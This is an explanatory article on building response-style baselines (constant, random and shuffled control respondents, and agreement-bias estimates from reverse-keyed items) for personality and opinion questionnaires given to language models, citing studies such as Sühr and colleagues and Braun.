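# Response-style baselines for questionnaires given to language models

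## Why a questionnaire score from a language model needs a baseline

Researchers give language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, and report the scores as a model's personality, political opinions or attitude to risk. Such a score may reflect what the questions ask, but it may also come from a habit of answering, such as agreeing or picking the last option, that would have produced much the same score with quite different questions. A response-style baseline is the score that a respondent who followed such a habit and ignored the content would get on the same questionnaire.

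Suppose a program answers "agree" to every statement it receives. It is given ten statements about extraversion, such as "I am the life of the party", with a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). "Agree" counts as 4, so the program averages 4.0, which would indicate a highly extraverted person. If five of the statements are replaced with ones like "I keep quiet around strangers", agreeing with those five counts against extraversion, and each of those answers scores 2. The average drops to 3.0, the middle of the scale, although the program has not changed. Some language models do answer this way. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, and five of them each gave a single number for all 300 items.

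### Items, keying and recoding

An item is one statement or question in a questionnaire. A trait is the disposition, opinion or state that the items are supposed to measure, and a scale is a group of items that measure one trait. "Scale" can also mean the row of answers under each item, as in an agreement scale, which runs from disagreement to agreement. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. Meyer and colleagues give an example for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset, in which "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

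Before averaging, the researcher recodes the reverse-keyed answers so that a high number always means more of the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, the researcher subtracts each of these answers from 6. An anxious person who answers 5 to the worrying item and 1 to the cool-headed one then has two 5s. A respondent who answers 4 to both has a 4 and a 2, which average to 3, the midpoint of the scale.

The keying balance of a scale is the share of its items that are reverse-keyed, and a scale is balanced when that share is one half. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains that balance protects the total score from a respondent's bias toward agreeing, because whatever the bias adds on forward-keyed items it subtracts on reverse-keyed ones. The bias still affects the answers to individual items, and the Japanese study had to include a separate variable for the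 tendency to agree to model these properly. Many widely used questionnaires have few or no reverse-keyed items, so even their total scores lack this protection.

### How a model fills in a questionnaire

The researcher has to convert a model's text into a point on the scale. The simplest method is to let the model write a reply and have software search it for a number. One prompt in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) presents one statement at a time and asks for only the number a typical human would give. A freely written reply may contain no usable answer. Xie and colleagues (2025) found that major models refused standard human scales at rates near 30%, as summarised in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026).

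Constrained output lets the model produce only one of the allowed answers, so every item gets a number, even those on which the model would otherwise have hedged or declined. Meyer and colleagues used this method for the 46 open-source models in their panel and searched the written replies of the ten proprietary models for answers.

Researchers can also get an answer without having the model write one. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) put the item and its scale into a prompt and ranked the possible answers, such as "1" and "5", by their log probabilities. This method requires access to those probabilities, but it is useful for studying response habits because it shows whether the choice between 3 and 4 was close,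 which can't be seen from a printed "4".

Researchers can give a model each item in a separate conversation or all the items in the same one. Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item separately so that one item could not influence the answer to another. A person with a paper form sees the whole list, and researchers who want to imitate that keep the earlier items and answers in the conversation, which means the answers are no longer independent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that models drifted toward the socially desirable end of each trait, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as items accumulated.

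Studies also differ in what they count as one respondent. Meyer and colleagues treated each model as a single person and switched off random sampling. Serapio-García and colleagues collected 1,250 sets of answers from a model by varying the instructions and adding short self-descriptions such as "I like to remodel homes". Averaging over many such variants can hide a response pattern that would be visible in a single run, or reduce the effect of a quirk in one prompt.

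### Five habits of answering

A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the item says. Five of them matter most for language models.

| Response style | Tendency | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias (acquiescence) | To agree with items whatever they say; a negative value means a tendency to disagree | Agreeing with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" |
| Extreme responding | To choose the end points of the scale | Using only 1 and 5 on a five-point scale |
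| Midpoint responding | To choose the middle of the scale | Answering "neither agree nor disagree" to nearly everything |
| Position bias | To choose an option because of its place in the list | Picking the last answer, even after someone has reversed the list |
| Label bias | To choose an option because of its letter or number | Picking B whether B is the gamble or the safe payment |

A model that answers 5 throughout a questionnaire could have a habit of agreeing, choosing end points, choosing the last option or choosing the number 5. These habits are hard to tell apart on an ordinary questionnaire because "strongly agree" is usually an end point, the last option and the number 5. Only reverse-keyed items and reordered or relabelled options can separate them.

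Survey researchers also study the tendency to give socially desirable answers. This tendency does not belong in the table because a program that ignores content cannot imitate it. A respondent has to understand some of what an item says to know which answer would look good.

### What survey research found in people

Psychologists have studied response styles for almost a century and have disagreed about their importance for much of that time. Lee Cronbach, an American educational psychologist, began with school examinations. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* describes Cronbach's 1942 work on true-false tests, where some students reliably lean toward "true" when they do not know the answer. A weak student with this habit gets the true statements right by luck, so those statements are worse than the false ones at distinguishing students who know the subject from students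 who do not. In 1946 Cronbach defined a response set as a habit or passing disposition that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. By 1950 he was writing about remedies, including changing the form of the test, rewriting its directions and computing a separate score for the habit to correct for it.

Researchers then began to study the habit itself. In 1960 Couch and Keniston published a paper on "yeasayers" and "naysayers" that treated agreement as a personality variable and described yeasayers as extroverted, expressive and impulsive. But someone who agrees with every statement will also agree that they are impulsive. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, relay the criticism that studies of this type measure personality with rating scales, so the personality scores may contain the response style they are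 supposed to explain.

Rorer went much further in 1965 and called acquiescence a "myth". Bentler, Jackson and Messick published a rebuttal in 1971. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A New Model for Acquiescence*, describe the view most researchers now seem to hold, that content influences answers and acquiescence does so to a smaller degree. Part of the dispute was about instruments. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, an article in *Psychological Bulletin*, found that agreement bias was a major factor on scales of authoritarianism, which used ambiguous items and scored them all in one direction, but not on the MMPI, a large clinical personality inventory. The article attributed the bias to people falling back on agreement when they are uncertain. If something similar holds for language models, they are likely to answer from habit when an item makes little sense for a machine.

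Later estimates of the size of response-style effects vary with what the researchers measured. Krosnick put the effect of acquiescence at around 10% in 1999, a figure that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats. In *Response style behavior*, Kieruj and Moors (2013) analysed the answers of 6,843 members of a Dutch household panel to three balanced sets of attitude questions, with answer scales of 5 to 11 points. They found extreme responding at every scale length but only weak evidence of acquiescence. Response styles can have a much larger effect on correlations between scales. In data that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite, health consciousness correlated with quality consciousness at 0.40 and with ethnocentrism at 0.28. After the researchers controlled for response styles, the correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.02. Primi and colleagues concluded in *True or False Keying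 Direction and Acquiescence* that, in schools, acquiescence makes scales with only forward-keyed items worse at predicting outside criteria.

Simulation can show when response styles do damage, because the true values are known. Plieninger (2018), in *Towards a deeper understanding of response styles through psychometrics*, generated artificial answers from a statistical model in which a trait and a response style (extreme responding or acquiescence) jointly determine what a respondent picks. He then analysed the answers without correcting for style and compared the resulting reliability coefficients and correlations with what they should have been. Across a wide range of conditions the bias was often small to negligible, but it grew as the correlation between the trait and the style grew. This makes sense because a style unrelated to the trait raises the scores of some high scorers and some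 low scorers alike, whereas a style that is stronger in people with more of the trait systematically widens the differences between scores, and the analyst mistakes the added difference for a difference in the trait.

This is fair reassurance about people, but it has limited bearing on language models. Every artificial respondent in the simulation had a trait that helped determine its answers, and we don't know whether any trait influences a language model's answers.

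### What the scores are for, and what a norm table leaves out

This doubt matters because researchers rely on the scores. Serapio-García and colleagues used personality scores to test whether prompts could give a model's writing a chosen character. Meyer and colleagues review studies that treat answers to political and moral questionnaires as evidence that models hold stable, liberal-leaning views. If agreement is the liberal answer on most items, a model that tends to agree whatever the statement says will score as liberal. Researchers have also used choices between lotteries to classify models as risk-averse or risk-seeking, which bears on safety. If the gamble is always option B, a model that favors the letter B will appear risk-seeking.

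Response styles can also distort scores on questionnaires about inner states. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* covers scales of mindfulness and of meaning in life, and includes a prompt for the model to reflect on its "actual processing". On a list of forward-keyed statements about distress, a model that tends to agree will appear to suffer, and one that tends to disagree will appear content. Some researchers also use models as stand-ins for human participants. A response style shared by all the simulated people could then link opinions that real people do not hold together.

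Psychologists usually interpret a raw score with a norm table, which lists how a large sample of people scored and so can show, for instance, that someone is more extraverted than 85% of adults. Such samples exist for many of the questionnaires that researchers give to models; one archive for the 300-item inventory has 20,993 respondents. But a norm table gives a rank to any score, however it was produced, including the score of the program that always agrees. A balanced scale does not prevent this. If people averaged 3.8 on a balanced scale of agreeableness, the program's 3.0 would put it well below the average person, and a reader of the table would call it disagreeable even though it agreed with every item.

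Norms work for people because people's answers depend mostly on what the items say. Meyer and colleagues attribute 9–16% of the differences between people on the inventory to response bias, against 81–90% of the differences between models, so the same score calls for a different explanation when it comes from a model. Comparing ranks across the two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the trait in the same way in both. This is doubtful because factor analysis, a method for finding which items go together, failed to recover the usual five personality traits from models' answers in work by Wang and colleagues (2025), and because an item such as "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life.

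Human data are still useful for showing that a questionnaire can detect a trait when respondents have it and read the items. They cannot show what a respondent that does not read the items would score with the same items, keying and answer scale, so the researcher has to build such a respondent.

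## Building control respondents that ignore the questions

A control respondent is a few lines of code that pick an answer option for each item by a fixed rule that ignores the item's content. The researcher scores its answers exactly as they score the language model's, including keying, recoding and treatment of missing answers, and the result is the response-style baseline. If the rule involves chance, the researcher runs it thousands of times, and the baseline is the whole distribution of scores.

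Control respondents take almost no compute to build because no language model has to run. Choosing the rule they follow is harder. Each rule imitates a different response habit, and a model can easily beat one control while doing no better than another.

### Which control fits which claim

| Control respondent | Rule | Claim it is the right comparison for |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Gives every item the same number, such as 4, 2 or the midpoint | The model is high or low on a trait |
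| Fixed position | Picks the option in the same place in the list every time | The model prefers a kind of option, such as the gamble |
| Uniformly random | Picks every option with equal probability | The model's answers are more than noise |
| Random with the model's own frequencies | Draws from the mix of answers that the model gave across the questionnaire | The model's answers depend on what the items say |
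| Random with human frequencies per item | Draws from the answers that people gave to that item | The model answers as people typically do |

The best-known constant respondent always agrees, like the simple bot that Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) use as an illustration in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. A researcher also needs one that always disagrees, because Meyer and colleagues found models on both sides of the unbiased point, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". A respondent that always chooses the midpoint is worth including too, because every model in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) chose the midpoint at least as often as people did.

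A respondent can match a constant respondent either by ignoring the items or by answering them honestly, and the score cannot distinguish the two. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) includes data from 374 people who had not used the Internet in the past month. Of these, 69% chose the lowest option on every item of a questionnaire about PCs, and their answers were probably honest. None of the 25 simulated people with the same background chose the lowest option on every item.

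A fixed-position respondent is the same as a constant one as long as the options stay in the same order. If the researcher reverses the order of a 1-to-5 scale in half of the runs, a respondent that always picks the last option gives 5 in one half and 1 in the other, so it averages 3 whether or not the item is reverse-keyed. For choices between lotteries, the baseline is the share of problems in which the gamble is in the position the respondent always picks. If the gamble is option B in eight problems out of ten, a respondent that always picks B takes the gamble 80% of the time. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) plotted a model that always answers "A" and one that never does as the two extremes, and compared models with uniformly random answers.

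The uniformly random respondent averages 3 on a five-point scale, but its score varies between runs. One answer has a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41), and the average of n answers has a standard deviation of 1.41/√n. With ten items that is 0.45, so about 95% of random respondents score between 2.1 and 3.9. A model that scores 3.7 on such a scale therefore can't be distinguished from a random respondent. A program that answers 4 to every item scores outside this range if every item is forward-keyed, so a score outside the range is little evidence of a trait.

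The control that uses the model's own answer frequencies is harder to beat. If a model answered 4 on 60% of the items and 2 on the rest, the control also gives 60% fours and 40% twos, but assigns them without regard to the items' content. This preserves the model's tendency to choose certain numbers. A researcher can also estimate the frequencies separately. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes a method from Zhao and colleagues (2021), who gave a model an input with no content and measured the probability of each answer. For a questionnaire, this would mean replacing the item with a blank or meaningless text and keeping the answer scale.

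A control that draws its answers from human frequencies per item is slightly odd, because those frequencies reflect people's reading of the items, even though the program never processes the text. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, built one from the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about their work and compared it with 37 language models answering as those employees. On a measure of how closely the answer distributions matched the human ones, where 1 is perfect, the control scored 0.997 and the best model 0.90. On the correlations between items, the control scored only 0.011, because it draws each answer independently, while the best model scored 0.81. This control therefore undermines a claim that a model gives typical human answers, but not a claim that its answers correlate as people's do. Testing the second claim requires a stronger statistical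 baseline that preserves correlations.

### The score of a constant respondent

No simulation is necessary for a respondent that gives the same answer c to every item. Let p be the share of reverse-keyed items. On a scale from 1 to 5, the respondent scores c on each forward-keyed item and, after recoding, 6 − c on each reverse-keyed one. Its average is

score = (1 − p)c + p(6 − c) = c − 2p(c − 3).

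The second form shows the effect of keying more clearly. The score is c when no items are reverse-keyed, and it moves toward 3 in proportion to the share of reverse-keyed items. At p = 0.5, c cancels out and the score is 3 for every constant answer.

| Share of reverse-keyed items (p) | Always 2 | Always 3 | Always 4 | Always 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
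| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

On other scales, the sum of the lowest and highest answers replaces the 6, so a scale from 1 to 7 uses 8. If a random respondent uses the same answer probabilities for every item, the formula also gives its expected score, with its average raw answer in place of c.

Suppose a model scores 3.5 out of 5 for extraversion. If 30% of the items are reverse-keyed, a program that always answers 4 would score 3.4, so the model's score is hardly evidence of extraversion. On a balanced scale, where half the items are reverse-keyed, any program that always gives the same answer would score 3.0, so a 3.5 is harder to attribute to response style.

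Questionnaires that cover several traits often have a different keying balance for each, so a respondent who gives the same answer to every item can score differently across traits. The Lithuanian study used a scale of attitudes to change with five reverse-keyed items out of 18, and a work performance questionnaire with none. An employee who answered 4 throughout would score about 3.4 for attitude to change. On the performance questionnaire, they would score 4.0 for both task performance and counterproductive behavior. A reader might infer that the employee is productive, undermines colleagues and has mixed feelings about change, but the scores differ only because of the keying.

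### The shuffle test

Constant respondents are too simple a comparison for a model that answers with several different numbers. The shuffle test instead compares it with a control that gives the model's own answers in random order.

1. Recode the model's answers and compute its score.
2. Go back to the raw answers, before recoding, and deal them out to the items at random.
3. Recode the answers that have landed on reverse-keyed items and compute the score again.
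4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times.
5. Count the shuffles whose score is at least as extreme as the model's. Call this number k. The p-value is (k + 1)/(K + 1).

(The p-value is unrelated to p, the share of reverse-keyed items.) The order of the steps matters because shuffling after recoding only rearranges the recoded numbers, so their average never changes.

On a balanced scale of ten items, a model answers 4, 5, 4, 4 and 5 to the forward-keyed items and 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones, which recode to 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4, so its score is 4.2. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten raw answers go to the forward-keyed items. Only the model's own arrangement gives 4.2, and only swapping the two groups of answers gives 1.8, which is equally far from the midpoint. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.008. A respondent that ignored the items would be very unlikely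 to match its high and low answers to the keying this well. For a constant respondent, every shuffle gives the observed score, so k = K and the p-value is 1.

Longer questionnaires have too many arrangements to list, so the researcher draws K of them at random. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula then adds 1 to both numbers. If the answers have nothing to do with the items, the model's own arrangement is one more random arrangement, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. The chance that k or fewer shuffles match or exceed it is therefore (k + 1)/(K + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes the same point by counting the original arrangement as one of the shuffles, which makes the formula an ordinary proportion.

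Many researchers use k/K instead, and the difference can matter. Phipson and Smyth's formula gives a false rejection rate of 9.5% for a test at the 5% level with only 20 shuffles. The problem is more serious when there are many tests. In their genomics example, with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and correcting for multiple testing would leave those p-values at zero. A researcher who tests dozens of models on dozens of scales faces a similar but milder problem.

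The test cannot work when all items are forward-keyed. To see this, let S be the sum of all raw answers, F the sum of those that land on forward-keyed items, and r the number of reverse-keyed items. The recoded total is

F + 6r − (S − F) = 2F − S + 6r.

Shuffling cannot change S or r, so the total changes only when F changes. If every item is forward-keyed, F equals S, so every shuffle gives the same total as the observed answers. The p-value is then 1 whether or not the model read the questions. A few reverse-keyed items help only a little. With one reverse-keyed item among ten, the total depends only on which of the ten answers lands on that item, so the exact p-value cannot fall below 0.1.

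When a questionnaire measures several traits, researchers can shuffle answers between traits instead. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did the equivalent by shuffling the items' trait labels 1,000 times and computing a p-value for each of eight models. The statistic was the share of variation in a model's item scores that the labels explain. For a questionnaire with 40 items on ten values, random labels explain (10 − 1)/(40 − 1), or 23%, on average. The real labels explained 53% on average across the models, but only 20% for GPT-OSS-20B, no better than random labels. This version can work without reverse-keyed items, but it detects only whether a model gives similar answers to items on the same topic. A model could do that without distinguishing statements for a value from statements against it.

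Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran a factor analysis on each model's answers and measured how well the resulting pattern matched the human one. To estimate the match expected by chance, they shuffled the item labels of the model's pattern 500 times. On a work engagement questionnaire, the average match was 0.86 out of 1, but the shuffled patterns averaged 0.76. Ten of the 37 models did not do significantly better than chance.

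### What careless people teach about controls

Survey researchers had to deal with respondents who ignore the questions long before language models existed. They often simulate such people to find out whether a screening method would catch them. Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, simulated six types:

- straightlining, which repeats one answer throughout
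- a repeated pattern, such as 1-5-1-5
- a personal preference for certain answer categories
- uniformly random answers
- a mixture of straightlining, category preference and random answers
- attentive answers that turn random halfway through

Straightliners are constant respondents, and people with category preferences resemble the control that uses a model's own frequencies. The catalogue above has no control for respondents who answer in a pattern or switch midway, whose answers depend on an item's position in the questionnaire. Such respondents can pass the shuffle test without reading the items. If forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items alternate, a program that answers 5-1-5-1 gets a perfect 5.0 after recoding and a tiny p-value. The same happens if all the reverse-keyed items come in the second half and a program agrees with the first half and disagrees with the second. The shuffle test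 assumes that a respondent who ignores content is equally likely to produce any arrangement of its answers, which is not true of these two programs.

If the items appear in a new random order for each run, an answer pattern can line up with the keying only by luck. A model that answers the first hundred items attentively and then carelessly, out of habit, may still pass the test as a whole. Running the test separately on the first and last parts of the questionnaire would reveal the change, if each part has enough reverse-keyed items. This check is most relevant when earlier items and answers stay in the conversation.

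*When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023), a paper on detecting when carelessness begins, adds a "middling" type, which chooses at random among the three middle answers of five. Middling respondents are hard to detect because attentive people often choose those answers too. For models that avoid the ends of the scale, they may be a more realistic control than a respondent that always chooses the midpoint.

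Methods for detecting careless respondents vary in how much they catch. The simplest compute summary statistics for each respondent. *Resquin*, a tutorial by Kraemer, Eser and colleagues on software for survey data, computes the standard deviation of each person's answers and counts their midpoint, agreeing and extreme answers. One person in the tutorial's German data answered 4 on a seven-point trust scale for all ten institutions, from the police to the European Union, giving a standard deviation of zero. Yet on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a whole set of answers is, this person looked more typical than three quarters of the sample. Constant answers near the middle of the scale are close to the average person's answers, so a method that looks for unusual answers will miss them.

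Screening for long runs of identical answers has the opposite limitation. In Kim's simulations it worked only against straightlining.

*SURVEYMAN* (Tosch and Berger, 2014) used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable answers are. The system shuffles unordered options separately for each person, so someone who always clicks the first option ends up with random answers, and one test can catch both these people and those who answer at random. For each respondent, the system adds up q log₂ q over their answers, where q is the share of all respondents who gave the same answer. It flags people whose totals fall outside a range that it estimates by resampling the data. In three online runs of a survey on word formation, it flagged about 6%, 6% and 15% of respondents. Those flagged in the third run strongly preferred particular positions, which suggests that the method was finding the right people.

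Mixture models treat the sample as a blend of two groups: people whose answers are driven by a trait, and people who follow their category preferences. The model estimates each person's probability of belonging to either group. In Kim's simulations, this did better than Kim's own method when careless and honest total scores overlapped and at least a fifth of respondents were careless, though every method made some errors under those conditions. Kim's method uses only total scores, and overlap is common in real data. Among 394 people who filled in a Big Five questionnaire online, about a third failed at least one of two attention checks, but their scores were spread over most of the range. Kim's method estimated that only 8–28% of respondents were careless, depending on the trait.

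Entropy scores and mixture models are both used to estimate normal answering from the sample, so they require most respondents to be attentive, which is doubtful for language models. If most language models in a panel answer habitually, regardless of the items' content, one that reads the items will look abnormal. A researcher could reduce this risk by adding human respondents and simulated controls to the data and checking which group each model is grouped with.

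Questions with known answers can detect random answering without comparing respondents with the rest of the sample. Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2024), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, used one in surveys of doping among elite athletes. With two options, a random answer is wrong half of the time, so doubling the share of wrong answers gives the share of random ones. The correction matters because random answering pulls estimates toward 50%. If a quarter of athletes dope and half of all respondents answer at random, the survey will put doping at about 38%. Respondents must be able to answer the control question, though. Sayed and colleagues asked athletes whether they held a licence, which all of them did, but some may not have known it because their sports association had arranged it. Language models require the same care, because many facts about oneself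 that are obvious to a person are not obvious to a model.

### How a baseline can mislead

The most common problem is probably a control that is too easy to beat. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined their measures into a similarity score from 0 to 1, on which an always-midpoint respondent scored 0.099, the control with human frequencies scored 0.444 and the best language model scored 0.814. Comparing the model only with the midpoint respondent would make it look far more impressive than comparing it with the human-frequency control. A similar mistake can occur on balanced scales, where every constant respondent scores exactly 3.0. Any other score then seems to beat the baseline, but a uniformly random respondent on a ten-item scale also misses 3.0 by at least 0.3 more than half of the time. Reporting the strongest plausible control and the spread of its scores avoids both problems.

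Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing the control after seeing the data. A score of 3.5 on a scale with 30% reverse-keyed items is above the always-4 respondent's 3.4 and below the always-5 respondent's 3.8, so someone who already knows the score can choose the control that gives the result they want. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the controls, the statistic and the direction of the test in advance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that they settled their analysis plan, including the baselines, before making any calls to a language model, and they list two later additions. They also mention adding an instruction to the prompt because several models drifted to the middle of the scale in pilot runs, so the plan may not have been entirely independent of the data. A control based on human frequencies has an unfair advantage if those frequencies come from the same people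 the model is judged against, so it is better to take them from other people.

The last mistake is to treat repeated samples from one model as independent people. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gave each simulated person the same questionnaire five times, reordering the items each time. Of 9,000 trait scores, 61% were identical in all five runs and 78% varied by no more than a third of a point, although a few varied by as much as 2.67 points. Without personas, Sühr and colleagues found too little variation between runs to do a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures, which make sampling more random.

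Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the questionnaires to the same 30 simulated employees 20 times per model, and the typical correlation between repeats was 0.87. Under the standard formula for clustered samples, those 600 completed questionnaires carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. A researcher who enters all 600 as separate people will get error bars about four times too narrow.

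Stacking runs has the same effect on the shuffle test. If a model's answers have a weak and meaningless tilt, shuffling 100 near-copies separately will produce a tiny p-value. The researcher should first average each item's answers over the runs, then shuffle once, which gives one p-value per model. Song and colleagues likewise averaged over two versions of their prompt before testing. Extra runs make the estimate of a model's answers more precise, but researchers need more items to support a claim about one model's trait and more models to support a claim about models in general.

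## Measuring agreement bias with reverse-keyed items

A control respondent shows what score a habit would produce, but not how strong that habit is in a particular language model. A researcher can estimate the strength of agreement bias from the model's own answers if the questionnaire has both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A trait shifts agreement with the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing raises agreement with both.

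### Separating the trait from the bias

The simplest way to use this difference is to treat each answer as a sum:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise.

Here x is the raw answer, before recoding, and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The value of k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait θ has the same units as the answers, so an unbiased respondent with θ = 4 averages 4 on forward-keyed items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones. The agreement bias b is the number of points the respondent adds to every answer. Noise covers everything else, including quirks of individual items.

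Let F be the average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones. If the noise averages out, then

F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b.

Adding the two equations cancels θ, and subtracting them cancels b, which gives the two estimates:

b = (F + R)/2 − m

θ = m + (F − R)/2

Suppose a language model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of a five-point extraversion scale and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. The mean of the two averages is 3.8, which is 0.8 above the scale's midpoint of 3, so the agreement bias is 0.8. Half the difference between them is 0.4, so the trait score is 0.4 above the midpoint, or 3.4. A researcher would report a strong extravert (4.2) from the forward-keyed items alone, but a mild introvert (3.4 recoded to 2.6) from the reverse-keyed items alone.

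The trait estimate of 3.4 is also the average of 4.2 and 2.6, so it equals the ordinary score on a balanced scale. If the share of reverse-keyed items is p, the ordinary score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, so the same model would score 3.72 on a scale with 30% reverse-keyed items. A control respondent that gives the same answer c throughout has θ = 3 and b = c − 3. Substituting these values gives the baseline formula for constant respondents.

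The two estimates also work on unbalanced scales, because the researcher averages each kind of item separately before combining the averages. But they are less precise when there are few items of one kind. If single answers vary around their expected values with standard deviation s, both estimates have a standard error of (s/2)√(1/n_F + 1/n_R), where n_F and n_R are the numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. With s = 1 and ten items, the standard error is 0.32 for a five-five split and 0.53 for a nine-one split. The researcher should calculate s from the spread between items, not between repeated runs.

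F and R always yield estimates of θ and b, even for a respondent that the equation does not describe. A program that answers at random gets θ = 3 and b = 0 on average, the same as an unbiased person with a moderate trait. A bias near zero is therefore not evidence that a model read the items. A large b could come from a habit of agreeing or from something else that raises both averages, and F and R alone are not enough to tell which.

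### An always-agree program and a million people

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues applied this idea to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They recoded the answers to reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average for those items from the average for forward-keyed ones. In the notation above, their "agree bias" is (θ + b) − (θ − b), or 2b. Their always-agree program scores 5 on every forward-keyed item and 1 on every reverse-keyed item after recoding. Its agree bias is 4, so b = 2, the highest possible value on a five-point scale.

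The researchers compared the models with 1,015,342 people who had taken the questionnaire online, whose average agree bias was close to zero. GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had about 1.5, so b was about 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the values came from the human distribution (p < 0.005). GPT-4's agree bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not significant.

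Sühr and colleagues counted an unusable answer as 3, which pulls the estimates toward the midpoint for a model that often declines to answer. Their formula also pools the items of all five traits, and it equals 2b exactly only if all the traits have the same keying balance or all have the same score. For example, an unbiased respondent might score 4.5 on a trait with eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items, and 2 on a trait with two forward-keyed and eight reverse-keyed items. The recoded forward average is then 4.0 and the recoded reverse average is 2.5, so the pooled agree bias is 1.5 although b is zero. Calculating b within each trait and then averaging avoids this problem.

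Sühr and colleagues suggested that the bias might come from training on human feedback, if the people who rate a model's replies prefer replies that agree with them. This is plausible, but all three models had such training, so comparing them cannot test it.

### Agreement and the word "yes"

Many surveys ask yes/no questions instead of using a five-point scale. The same arithmetic applies, with the share of "yes" answers in place of the average and 50% as the midpoint. The researcher still needs a reversed version of each question.

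Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, measured agreement bias without reverse-keyed items. They took 176 two-option questions from an American opinion panel and reworded each to suggest the first option. For example, a question about whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now", with "yes" and "no" as options. They drew 50 answers per question from nine models and measured how much more often each model chose the suggested option after the rewording.

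Six models moved significantly toward the suggested option, by 2 to 19 points, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 moved 12 points away from it and two models showed no significant change. Some of the positive results are hard to interpret because the same models also responded to typos and scrambled letters, which have little effect on people. The researchers tested these changes separately on the original questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved 5.5 points toward the suggested option after the rewording, but 12 to 29 points away from it when the questions had typos or scrambled letters. Only three of the six models, all with 70 billion parameters, responded to the suggestion without also responding significantly to the typos.

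Daniel Braun considered the "wouldn't you agree" wording ambiguous, since "yes" and "no" can both signal agreement with a negative question. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, he used plainer wordings and gave five models many more questions, 7,595 in total, about legal texts. The questions came from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had five versions. The neutral version named both options, such as "Valid" and "Void", another asked for a yes or no, and the other three began "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree".

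Braun concluded that models do not share the human tendency to agree. In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version, by 31% to 203%. Four also answered "no" to the "disagree" version more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version, even though "no" then means accepting the first option. He inferred that the models favor the word "no" regardless of what it means. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

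His counts give less support to this conclusion than the percentages suggest. Because "no" to "Do you disagree?" means the first option, it is more natural to compare it with how often a model chose the first option. Llama-3.1-8B did so 2,915 times in the neutral version and answered "no" to the "disagree" version 1,390 times, so the rewording halved the number. It fell for the other four models too. The estimate of b, which needs only the "agree" and "disagree" versions, points toward "yes" in four of the five models:

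| Model (English questions) | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | b, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +13 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | +10 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | +14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −1 |

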